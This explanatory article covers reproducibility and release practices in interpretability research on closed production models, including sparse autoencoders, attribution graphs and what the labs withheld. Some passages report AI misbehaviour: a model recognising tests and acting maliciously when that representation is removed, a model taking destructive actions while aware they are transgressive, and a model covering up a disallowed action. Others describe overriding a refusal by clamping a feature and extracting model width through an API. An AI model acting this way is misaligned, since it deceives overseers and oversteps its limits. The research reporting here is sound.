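# Reproducibility and release practices in interpretability research on proprietary production models

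## What does an interpretability study consist of, and what does repeating it require?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. Researchers read the numbers that the model computes between its input and output, which someone testing it from outside cannot see. They look for patterns in these numbers that a person can name, then change the numbers to see whether the output changes accordingly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the work as a cycle of breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, testing the hypothesis against the model's behaviour, and starting again if it fails.

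Much of this research uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A model's weights are the numbers set during training that it uses in every computation. Some of the best-known results, however, concern production models, which companies serve to customers, such as versions of Claude, GPT or Gemini. These are usually closed models, meaning that the developer keeps the weights private. Outsiders can read a study of a closed model but cannot simply rerun it. How much of the study they can still check or reuse depends on what it consists of and which of those parts the developer releases.

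A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores determine which token is likely to come next. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. A model with 20 layers that reads a four-token sentence produces 80 residual-stream activations, each typically hundreds or thousands of numbers long.

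### One study from start to finish

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, then the medium-sized production model of Anthropic, the AI company where they worked. They used the exact version that customers were using. They chose to study the residual stream halfway through the model because it takes less compute to work with than the larger vectors inside each layer, and because they expected abstract concepts to appear there.

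The next step is to run a large body of text, the corpus, through the model and collect the activations. Single numbers in these vectors seldom mean anything readable. The usual explanation is superposition: a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so each concept is a direction in the space and the directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero:

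$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

Its decoder rebuilds the activation from the features that are active:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, a vector of $D$ numbers, rescaled so that its squared length averages $D$. $F$ is the number of features, much larger than $D$. $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this activation. Row $i$ of the encoder matrix $\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}$ is the direction that the SAE uses to detect feature $i$, and column $i$ of the decoder matrix $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it uses to write the feature back. The $b$ terms are learned offsets, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the rebuilt activation. Training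 adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the loss as small as possible. The loss is the average, over all activations, of $E(\mathbf{x}) + \lambda S(\mathbf{x})$, with

$$E(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{j=1}^{D} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2$$

$$S(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{F} d_i\, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

$E$ is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between each number in the activation and its rebuilt value. $S$ is the sparsity penalty, which increases with feature strength, and $\lambda$ (5 in this study) sets how steeply. The factor $d_i$ is the length of column $i$ of the decoder matrix. Without this factor, training could lower the penalty by making $f_i$ tiny and the decoder column long.

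For example, when $D = 2$ and $\mathbf{x} = (3, 4)$, one feature with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and strength 5 rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ exactly, with a penalty of $5\lambda$. Two features along the axes, with strengths 3 and 4, also rebuild it exactly, but with a penalty of $7\lambda$. The penalty therefore makes the loss lower for the explanation that uses one direction.

The full set of learned directions is called a dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the rebuilt activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning that none of 10 million sample tokens activated them, which leaves nearly 12 million in use.

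Features have no labels at first, so researchers read the passages on which a feature is most active and propose a description. One feature in the largest dictionary was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and on images of it. To test such labels, the team wrote a rubric that runs from 0 (the feature is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text), and had another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, score about 1,000 activations for each of four features. Strong activations fitted the labels well and weak ones less so. Claude 3 Opus is itself a closed model, so anyone repeating this step has to get access to it or replace it.

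Labels of this kind rest on correlation, so the team also intervened on the features. They clamped the bridge feature, holding it at ten times its observed maximum while the model ran, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they raised a feature associated with programming errors, the model produced an error message for code that had no bug.

### Probes, lenses and attribution graphs

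An SAE learns features from unlabelled activations, without researchers specifying which features to find. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled activations to detect one property they chose in advance. To build a probe for false statements, for example, researchers collect activations from a few hundred true and false sentences and fit a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ and an offset $b$ so that $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$ is positive when the activation $\mathbf{x}$ comes from a false sentence. A probe can show that information is present at some layer, but the model may not use it.

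A lens turns an intermediate activation into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the model's own final conversion step to a vector from an earlier layer. For the prompt "The capital of France is", filler words might top the list in early layers and "Paris" in later ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also covers the tuned lens, which learns a separate transformation for each layer, and the more recent Jacobian lens.

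Attribution graphs are more ambitious. An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, gave a model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Their graph has paths from the words Digital, Analytics and Group to features for saying the matching initial, and from there to a feature for saying "DAG". The nodes are active features, input tokens, candidate outputs and error terms for whatever the features miss. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

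$$A_{s \rightarrow t} = a_s\, w_{s \rightarrow t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source and $w_{s\rightarrow t}$ is how much the target's input rises per unit of it. To make these effects linear, the method replaces parts of the model with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts what those parts would output, and it holds the model's attention patterns fixed. The substitute is imperfect. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model, it agreed with the original's next token on half of a set of test prompts, from which the team had removed the easy cases. Correction terms make the substitute match exactly on the one prompt under study, but a match in output does not guarantee the same mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs by perturbing features and watching whether downstream features moved as the graph predicted. They mostly did.

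### Reproduction, replication and extension

Repeating a study can mean several things, and researchers don't agree on the terms. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. It defines replicability as getting consistent results across studies that ask the same question and gather their own data, and generalizability as how far a result holds in other settings. Machine-learning researchers make different distinctions. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) calls work "robust" if it keeps the data but changes the analysis, while *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) emphasizes a different team writing its own code.

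Here, reproduction means rerunning a study on the same model with the same materials to see whether the reported numbers return. For the bridge feature, that takes Claude 3 Sonnet, the original dictionary, the sample texts, the rubric, the judge model and the code. If the scores come back, they do follow from those materials. A badly written rubric would give the same misleading scores twice. Replication tests the same claim with a new run, new materials or another model. A second team could train its own dictionary on Claude 3 Sonnet and look for a feature that is active on the bridge; success would make it much less likely that the feature was an accident of one training run. (How much dictionaries vary between runs is a question in its own right.)

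Researchers without access to the original model can replicate a study only by extending it to another model, and what that can establish depends on whether the claim is general or about one model. "Sparse autoencoders find interpretable features in large models" is a general claim, so a success on an open-weight model supports it. "Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for errors in code" is about one model. Finding such a feature in another model makes the claim more plausible, but failing to find one does not refute it, because the two models may differ.

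The National Academies expect reproductions of many computations to agree almost bit for bit, but interpretability research falls well short of that. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reruns interpretability projects from their code and data, and applied it to 30 projects, ten written by humans and twenty by AI research agents. Over 90% had at least one failure in reproducibility, often because of model loading, mismatched array shapes or a broken software environment. In one of the AI-written projects, the reported correlation was 0.66 but the rerun gave 0.72, because the original had used only a subset of the examples. The 90% figure comes from a strict test, in which a project passed an item only if it passed in all three runs of the evaluator, and from a sample that was two-thirds AI-written. These projects came with code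 and data. A study released with neither may have the same faults, but outsiders would be unable to find them.

### Which parts work without the original weights

The parts of a study differ widely in how far they depend on the model.

| Part | What it is | Usable without the original weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model itself | Does not apply |
| Activations | Recorded vectors from chosen layers | Yes, to train or score a dictionary or probe. No new prompts and no interventions |
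| Corpus | Text run through the model | Yes, with any model |
| Dictionary | Encoder and decoder matrices | Only on recorded activations from the same model and layer, or to study the geometry of its directions |
| Probe | A weight vector and an offset | Only on recorded activations from the same model and layer |
| Prompts | Test inputs for particular behaviours | Yes, with any model |
| Labelling rubric | Rules for scoring feature labels | Yes, with any dictionary |
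| Analysis code | Programs that collect, train, intervene and compute | Yes, after adaptation to another model |
| Raw results | Scores, feature strengths, finished graphs | Yes, to recheck statistics and labels, but not to see whether the model really produces them |

Code can be reused on similar models because they support the same operations. TransformerLens, an open-source library that Sawant and Krejčí describe, lets researchers store, alter or remove activations while a model runs. The logic of such an experiment depends little on the model, but layer names and array shapes vary between models, which caused many of the failures that Bai and colleagues recorded.

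A dictionary trained on one model cannot simply be reused on another. Its encoder takes vectors of a fixed length $D$, so it cannot be applied to activations of a different length. Even if the lengths match, there is no reason to expect separately trained models to use the same coordinates. Suppose someone rotated a model's whole residual stream by a matrix $R$ and adjusted every layer to read and write in the rotated coordinates. Apart from some details of normalisation, the new model would produce the same text as the old one, but its activations would be $R\mathbf{x}$ instead of $\mathbf{x}$, and the old encoder would measure them along the wrong directions. Probes have the same problem. Dictionaries and probes also fit less well at a different layer of the same model, because every layer adds to the stream and so changes what the vectors contain.

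Dictionaries and probes trained on one model can be applied to another by translating between the two models' activations. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted a pair of affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus an offset) between the residual streams of a smaller and a larger model from the same family. They could then convert an activation from the larger model into the smaller model's space, apply the smaller model's dictionary, and convert the result back. Between two of Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models, the transferred dictionary did better than chance but clearly worse than one trained on the larger model, partly because a dictionary from a narrower model can cover only a limited part of the wider model's space. Probes transferred better. A probe trained on a 70-million-parameter model reached similar accuracy,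 through the map, to one trained directly on a 160-million-parameter model from the same family. The method is hard to use on closed models because fitting the maps requires activations from both models on the same text. An outsider who had a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet but none of its activations could not fit them.

Close relatives of the original model are a partial exception. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) applied dictionaries trained on base models to the chat versions of those models. For Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, these dictionaries worked almost as well as ones trained on the chat models themselves, after the team excluded the less than 1% of activations that were unusually large. They did not work for the first Gemma 2B model, apparently because tuning had changed its weights by an unusual amount. *How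 Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested the official dictionary for Gemma 3 1B before and after deleting some of the model's weights. The dictionary left 1.1% of the variance unexplained on the intact model. With half the weights deleted, that rose to 2.4% or 7.7%, depending on how the researchers chose which weights to delete. A dictionary can therefore still work after modest changes to its model, but researchers have to test it on the changed model's activations to learn how much change is too much.

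### Levels of access

There are several degrees of access between reading a paper about a model and holding its weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to submit inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and white-box access adds the weights, activations, gradients (measures of how the output would shift if an internal number changed) and the ability to fine-tune the model. The 2024 paper counts a view of inner activations as grey-box, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists full activations under white-box access, so it is safer to ask what a given person can actually do than to rely on the label.

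With text-only access, a reader of the Claude 3 Sonnet study could only have entered the same prompts and compared the model's ordinary answers. Permission to read activations allows most of the other steps, such as training a new dictionary, running a released probe, or checking whether the bridge feature is active on text about the bridge. Clamping requires permission to change activations as well. Computing the edges of an attribution graph requires a backward pass through the model, so a file of stored activations is not enough.

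Researchers who have the weights can do all of this without anyone's permission, even after the developer has withdrawn the model from service. They can run the same experiments without a copy of the weights if they have what *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* calls "de facto white-box" access, which lets outsiders run any procedure on the model but not copy its parameters. A full reproduction is then possible for as long as the developer keeps that access open. Such access remains rare. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that third parties often get only a black-box interface to frontier models, and that deeper access is at the developer's discretion.

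## What have laboratories published and withheld about their own production models?

Companies that study their own production models have mostly published the method, the main numbers and selected examples, and withheld the trained tools. Most of these studies come from Anthropic, and OpenAI has contributed one very large dictionary. Google DeepMind has released many dictionaries under the name Gemma Scope, but they are for its open-weight Gemma models, not for Gemini.

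### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Templeton and colleagues published their study of Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024 with a feature browser, a set of web pages showing text on which a feature is active. The paper's examples come from the 20 passages that activated a feature most strongly. Clicking on the feature's number opens a larger set, sampled at random. The random sample is the better test of a label, because the top passages show only the clearest cases and can make a feature look narrower than it is. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature is also weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transit infrastructure is also weakly active on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use.

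The paper also gives the loss function, the number of features, the sparsity coefficient and the full scoring rubric. Anthropic did not release the three dictionaries or the code that trained them. Templeton and colleagues describe Claude 3 Sonnet as "a proprietary model for both safety and competitive reasons" and say this is why they omit the model's size and the units on certain plots, and why they use a simplified tokenizer. The version posted to a preprint server in May 2026, two years after the original, keeps the same sentence.

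These omissions make the work harder to repeat. Another team would want to know how many features a dictionary of 34 million has per dimension of the model's activations, but the number of dimensions is unpublished. A plot without units shows the shape of a trend, such as the loss falling as compute increases, but does not help another team plan its compute budget. If the published text does not follow the model's own token boundaries, readers can see roughly which word activated a feature but cannot match activations token by token.

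Outsiders can recheck labels only for the features that the team chose to show. For the bridge feature, they can take the random sample, apply the rubric themselves or with a different judge model, and see whether strong activations still fit the label better than weak ones. Templeton and colleagues say that they picked the four features in their scoring exercise because they had straightforward interpretations. Outsiders cannot check the reported shares of variance explained and of dead features. They could test clamping for a day in May 2024, when Anthropic let the public chat with Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model with the bridge feature turned up. Visitors could confirm that the intervention had a dramatic effect, but they could not choose another feature or change the strength.

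OpenAI followed in June 2024 with *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues), which describes an autoencoder with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens of text. The activations came from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model, but the paper does not give the layer's number. OpenAI released its training code, along with autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small, whose weights had been public since 2019, but did not release the GPT-4 autoencoder. Its online feature viewer covered both models, so outsiders could read examples for GPT-4 features but could run new text only through the GPT-2 autoencoders.

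Gao and colleagues measured a dictionary's quality by replacing a model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and recording how much worse the model became at predicting text. Anyone can repeat this measurement for GPT-2 small. For GPT-4, they reported that the replacement reduced performance to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. Checking that figure would require the dictionary, the ability to alter GPT-4's activations, and OpenAI's data on how GPT-4's loss depends on training compute, none of which OpenAI has made public in usable form.

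### Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph has a path from "Dallas" to features for Texas and then to "Austin", which suggests that the model works out the state as an intermediate step. To test this, the team swapped the Texas features for those of another state and checked whether the answer changed to that state's capital.

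Anthropic published the finished graphs in interactive form. Readers can click on a node to see text on which its feature is active, and follow the edges into and out of it. This exposes more of the analysis than the Claude 3 Sonnet browser did. The researchers grouped related features by hand and named the groups, and a reader who thinks that a group labelled "Texas" is about the American South can examine its features and dispute the label. Others could also reanalyse the graphs, for example by grouping the features differently.

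Anthropic did not release the cross-layer transcoder behind the graphs, which has about 30 million features, so nobody else can produce a graph for a new prompt. This is a serious limit because the published graphs are a selection. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Outsiders can judge whether the published successes are convincing, but they cannot examine the failures or test whether the success rate would be much higher or lower on other prompts. Anthropic later supported the release of tracing code for open-weight models, which lets others test the method but not the findings about Claude 3.5 Haiku.

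### A worked example: 129 multiple-choice questions

A November 2025 note in *Circuits Updates* by Goel, Gurnee and colleagues is short enough to check claim by claim. They studied what happens when a user announces a harmful purpose before asking a factual question. They wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each, and paired each question with a statement of harmful intent. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered every question correctly without the statements, and 62 of the 129 (48.1%) correctly with them.

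Their explanation concerns attention, the part of a language model that moves information between token positions. An attention head compares the position where the model is about to answer with each earlier position, and copies more information from the positions that score highest. Leaving out a scaling constant, the score between a position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = (\mathbf{W}_Q\,\mathbf{x}_i)\cdot(\mathbf{W}_K\,\mathbf{x}_j)$$

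where $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $\mathbf{x}_j$ are the activations at the two positions, and $\mathbf{W}_Q$ and $\mathbf{W}_K$ are matrices belonging to the head. Suppose a dictionary rewrites each activation as a sum of features. The score then becomes a sum with one term for each pair of features, one at the answering position (the query side) and one at the earlier position (the key side), plus terms for whatever the dictionary misses. A positive term draws the head's attention to position $j$ and a negative term pushes it away. The note uses features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reads several layers at once.

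On an ordinary question, a query-side feature for needing an answer combines with a key-side feature for a correct answer, and the head attends to the correct option. When the user has stated a harmful purpose, a query-side feature that Goel and colleagues call "refuse and redirect" combines negatively with key-side features for harmful content. In an invented example, the correct option scores +5 for being correct and −4.5 for being harmful, which leaves 0.5. If the wrong option scores 1, the head attends to that instead. Suppressing the refusal feature removes the −4.5, so the head attends to the correct option again. When the team suppressed that one feature in the model, accuracy returned to 93%, or 120 of the 129 questions.

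An outsider can test the fall in accuracy with ordinary text access, for as long as Anthropic serves the model. The note gives an example question but not the full set, so a replication would need new questions. Chance alone could make two sets of 129 questions differ by up to about 12 percentage points, so a second team that found 40% or 58% would have confirmed the original result of 48.1%. Each question has two options, so guessing gives about 50%. The result might therefore mean that the model chooses more or less at random once the user states a harmful purpose, or that it reliably gives the wrong answer to about half the questions. Asking each question several times, with the options in both orders, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

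Goel and colleagues also claim that the model still represents which answer is correct, even when it gives the other one. Their evidence is that the "correct answer" feature was more active on the correct option in 93% of cases. Checking this requires the model's activations, the crosscoder, and enough examples of the feature on other text to establish that it tracks correctness rather than, say, how familiar a phrase is. The 93% happens to match the accuracy after suppression. If the same 7% of questions failed in both tests, that would support the proposed mechanism, and a table of results for each question would have shown whether they did.

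The team separately measured the strength of the harmful interaction. At one of the relevant heads, they computed the interaction for 1,000 random pairs of features, and the pair of interest lay 3.4 standard deviations below the average. If such values follow a bell curve, only about one random pair in 3,000 would be that low. However, the researchers had noticed this refusal feature because its interactions were strongly negative, and with so many possible pairs, some will be extreme by chance. Someone with the feature directions and the two matrices for that head could count how many other pairs are as extreme, but neither the directions nor the matrices are public.

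Suppression is stronger evidence because it changes the answers, but it is also the hardest part for an outsider to check, since it requires both the feature and permission to alter activations. A second team with that permission would probably begin by suppressing other refusal features by the same amount to see whether that also restores accuracy. They might then investigate why suppressing the harm feature on the correct answer did not reliably help, whereas raising it on the wrong answer brought accuracy to 81%. Goel and colleagues leave this asymmetry unexplained, though they suggest that the model may assess harm across many layers and add that their features do not capture everything that interacts with the refusal feature.

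Finally, the note reports that the base model, the version before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant, scored 100% even with the harmful statements. Testing this result requires only the model's outputs, but customers cannot query the base model, so nobody outside Anthropic can test it either.

Holding the note to the standard of a full paper would be unfair, because Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. But outsiders can test only one of its main claims, the fall in accuracy, and they have no way to test the part about mechanism.

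### The 2026 workspace paper

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* concerns a small set of internal representations that a model can report on and reason with. Anthropic presented the paper to general readers in *A global workspace in language models* in July 2026. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which information becomes consciously accessible when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. The paper takes no position on whether language models have experiences.

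Its main tool is the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers compute a matrix

$$\mathbf{J}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activation at the last layer and the same or a later position $t'$. The fraction measures how much the final activation shifts when the earlier one changes slightly. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over positions and 1,000 prompts, which removes effects specific to one prompt. The lens multiplies an activation by $\mathbf{J}_\ell$ and then proceeds like the logit lens, but it ranks words by how strongly the activation tends to make the model say them, now or later.

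In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is told to count to five and introspect deeply, and its visible answer counts to five. In the intermediate layers, the lens also ranks "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness" highly, although "halfway" and "done" appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Readers can inspect this prompt and several others in an interactive viewer, at every position and layer shown, and can enter the same prompt into Claude to confirm the visible answer. They cannot compute the lens for their own prompts, because $\mathbf{J}_\ell$ requires gradients from inside the model.

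The formula is complete enough for another team to apply to an open-weight model, and the paper points to such readouts on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features. The paper describes the closed models less precisely. The prompts used for the average come from "a pretraining-like distribution", and readouts are mostly uninterpretable in "roughly the first third of the model". A fraction is enough to compare models of different depths, but someone with access to Claude could not use it to work out exactly which layer to use. Since $\mathbf{J}_\ell$ has one row and one column for each dimension of the residual stream, publishing the matrix would disclose the model's width, the kind of detail that Anthropic withheld for Claude 3 Sonnet.

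Outsiders could not reproduce several of the paper's safety findings even with full access to the model that customers use, because the findings depend on other models, which Anthropic would also have to provide. One finding compares a finished model with its base version. Two others concern models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. In one disposed to write malicious code, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick". Another result comes from an ordinary alignment evaluation. The lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised a test, and removing those representations could cause malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. To recheck this, an outsider would need the test scenarios, permission to intervene on the model, and a control that removes unrelated representations of similar strength.

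### System cards and incident reports

Interpretability findings now also appear in system cards, the documents companies publish about a model's abilities and safety tests, where they support claims about whether a particular product is safe to release. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 acknowledges that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. It adds that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it acts.

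That claim is much larger than "a feature is active on mentions of a bridge", and it needs more evidence. A feature might be active during a destructive action because the model represents the action as wrong, or because the text contains words that often appear in discussions of wrongdoing. To tell these apart, a reader needs the transcripts, the features and their strengths, and comparable transcripts in which the same kind of action was permitted. *White-Box Interpretability*, an independent set of notes on the tests of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists feature labels such as "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The first label could fit authorised security work as well as an attack. According to the same notes, Anthropic trained the dictionary on a snapshot from late in the model's development, at a point about two-thirds of the way through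 its layers. If so, even someone with the released model would have to test whether the dictionary still fitted it.

Some of the data behind interpretability findings never leaves the company. One of Anthropic's system cards has a section on white-box analyses, part of which covers monitoring activations at scale during reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Customers get access to the model only after this stage, so they cannot recreate the training transcripts through text access.

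Incident reports have a similar problem because they describe one-off events. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment* page listed a report on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use, and an assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's interpretability researchers contribute to investigations of this kind, which often depend on what the model represented at the moment it acted. Rerunning an investigation would require the same model, the same software environment and the full record of the model's actions up to that point. Even if a report describes all of these, outsiders may still be unable to test its explanation.

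The following table sets out what readers received with the main studies.

| Study | Dictionary or other trained tool | Code or method | Prompts and raw data | Browser | Model details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, May 2024 | Withheld | Equations, main settings, scoring rubric | Samples of activating text | Yes, with random samples | Version named, size withheld, tokenizer simplified |
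| GPT-4, June 2024 | Withheld for GPT-4, released for GPT-2 small | Training code | Samples of activating text | Yes, for both models | Relative depth of the layer, size withheld |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, March 2025 | Withheld | Method in a companion paper | Prompts and finished graphs for selected cases | Interactive graphs | Version named, size withheld |
| Multiple-choice note, November 2025 | Withheld | Description in prose | Example question, overall accuracies | None | Version named |
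| Workspace paper, July 2026 | Readouts on selected prompts | Formula for the lens | Selected prompts, general description of the corpus | Interactive viewer | Version named, layers as a fraction of depth |

### The shift towards current models

Anthropic's research papers have often studied models that were no longer its newest. Claude 3 Sonnet was still in service when its study appeared, but Anthropic had already released a successor to Claude 3.5 Haiku by the time the multiple-choice note on that model came out. The workspace paper of July 2026 used examples from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. An April 2026 paper on emotion concepts studied the same model (listed in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a copy of the team's publication feed). System cards, by contrast, have to examine the model that the company is about to release, and incident investigations have to examine the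 model involved in the incident.

The balance is moving towards the newest models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on a long-term programme to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, it has turned to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

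Lindsey attributes the change partly to models doing more reasoning without writing it down. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without a written chain of reasoning. Outsiders with access to the model can test that claim by giving it problems and asking for only the answer, but they cannot test the monitors that Anthropic wants to build in response, which would read the model's activations directly.

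These priorities imply that a larger share of the team's work will concern current production models, because a monitor has to work on the deployed model and an investigation has to examine the model involved in the incident. This is inferred from the kinds of work Lindsey describes, not from a count of projects. The resulting claims will also be harder to test on an open-weight model, because many will concern one model's behaviour in one incident, such as why Claude covered up a disallowed action.

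## Why do laboratories withhold dictionaries, probes and analysis code?

Laboratories have only partly explained in public why they withhold these materials. Templeton and colleagues cited safety and competition as their reasons for omitting certain details of Claude 3 Sonnet. Their explanation did not mention the dictionaries, though the same reasons may apply. OpenAI gave similar reasons for leaving technical details out of its GPT-4 report. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that developers keep such details secret because models are expensive to train and easier to attack when attackers know more about them.

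Anthropic has also said that some of its research code depends on internal systems. Other possible reasons are protecting the weights from theft, preventing misuse of feature directions, keeping private text out of public examples, keeping monitors effective, and saving staff time. Outsiders attribute most of these to laboratories or infer them from what laboratories do. Templeton and colleagues may have included some of them in "safety", but they did not say.

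Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which discusses how the company considers safety when it publishes research, divides that research into three areas. Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general, and Anthropic generally doesn't publish it because it does not want to speed up progress. "Alignment capabilities" covers training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" covers work on whether models really are aligned, including mechanistic interpretability. The policy therefore favours publishing interpretability findings, which Anthropic has done. The essay does not mention dictionaries, probes or research code, so it is unclear whether Anthropic regards a dictionary as safety research to share or as part of the model to protect.

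### What a dictionary file discloses

The competitive argument is easiest to test on a dictionary, because releasing the file would reveal $D$, the width of the model's activations, which Anthropic has withheld. Each of the dictionary's two matrices has $D$ as one dimension and the number of features as the other, so anyone who opened the file could read off $D$.

The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 33,554,432 features. Anthropic did not publish the width, so the following calculation assumes 8,192, which is the width of LLaMA 65B, an open-weight model from Meta. The two matrices would then hold

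$$2 \times 33{,}554{,}432 \times 8{,}192 \approx 550 \text{ billion}$$

parameters, or 1.1 terabytes at two bytes each. (The learned offsets add only about 34 million more.) That is over eight times as many parameters as LLaMA 65B itself has. If the true width were 4,096, both figures would halve.

Size alone is a poor reason to withhold the file, although a file this large is awkward to host. Deleting the 65% of features that were dead would reduce it to roughly 385 gigabytes. At the same assumed width, the smallest of the three dictionaries would be about 34 gigabytes.

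Carlini and colleagues note that a model's width often correlates with its total number of parameters, but a competitor would also need to know the number of layers to estimate that total. In a common transformer design with width $D$, each layer has about $12D^2$ weights, or roughly 800 million when $D$ is 8,192. A model of that width would have about 32 billion parameters with 40 layers and 64 billion with 80. This formula does not hold for models that contain many specialised subnetworks and run only a few of them on each token.

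Companies treat a model's width as sensitive. Carlini and colleagues worked out the widths of several OpenAI production models using only the ordinary API, without any dictionary. Two older models, ada and babbage, had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and finding the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $200. After the team told the companies, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make this harder. The commercial value of knowing a model's width presumably falls as the model ages.

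A laboratory may also want to keep a dictionary because it paid for the training. But a competitor could not use the dictionary on its own model because, as explained earlier, the activations would be incompatible. The training method would be more useful to a competitor, and Anthropic published the method's equations and main settings. The main competitive reason to withhold the dictionary is therefore that it discloses information about the model's architecture.

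Another concern is the security of the weights. The strongest argument is that anything computed from a model narrows what a thief has to work out, and that several releases that look harmless might together reveal something important. Carlini and colleagues, who recovered a small part of a production model, say more cautiously that even this might help future attacks. However, a sparse autoencoder describes the directions that activations take at one layer. It does not contain the matrices that compute those activations, so it is not a working copy of any part of the model.

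The argument for withholding is stronger when the tool is a cross-layer transcoder like the one used to produce the Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs. A transcoder roughly imitates some of the model's computation, so a laboratory could reasonably be more careful about releasing one than about releasing a sparse autoencoder.

### What the directions are worth to someone else

Someone who had the dictionary but not the model's weights could compute the angle between any two feature directions and check, for example, whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature lies closer to features for other San Francisco landmarks than to features for bridges elsewhere. With a list of labels, they could also count how many features concern law or programming and see whether features with similar labels cluster together. But they could not find out which features are active on a new prompt or change the model's behaviour.

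This limits both the scientific value of releasing the file and the potential for misuse. Feature directions can be harmful when used with a model. Claude 3 Sonnet normally refused to write a scam email, but it wrote one when Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for scam emails at ten times its maximum activation. Ordinary customers cannot clamp the model's features.

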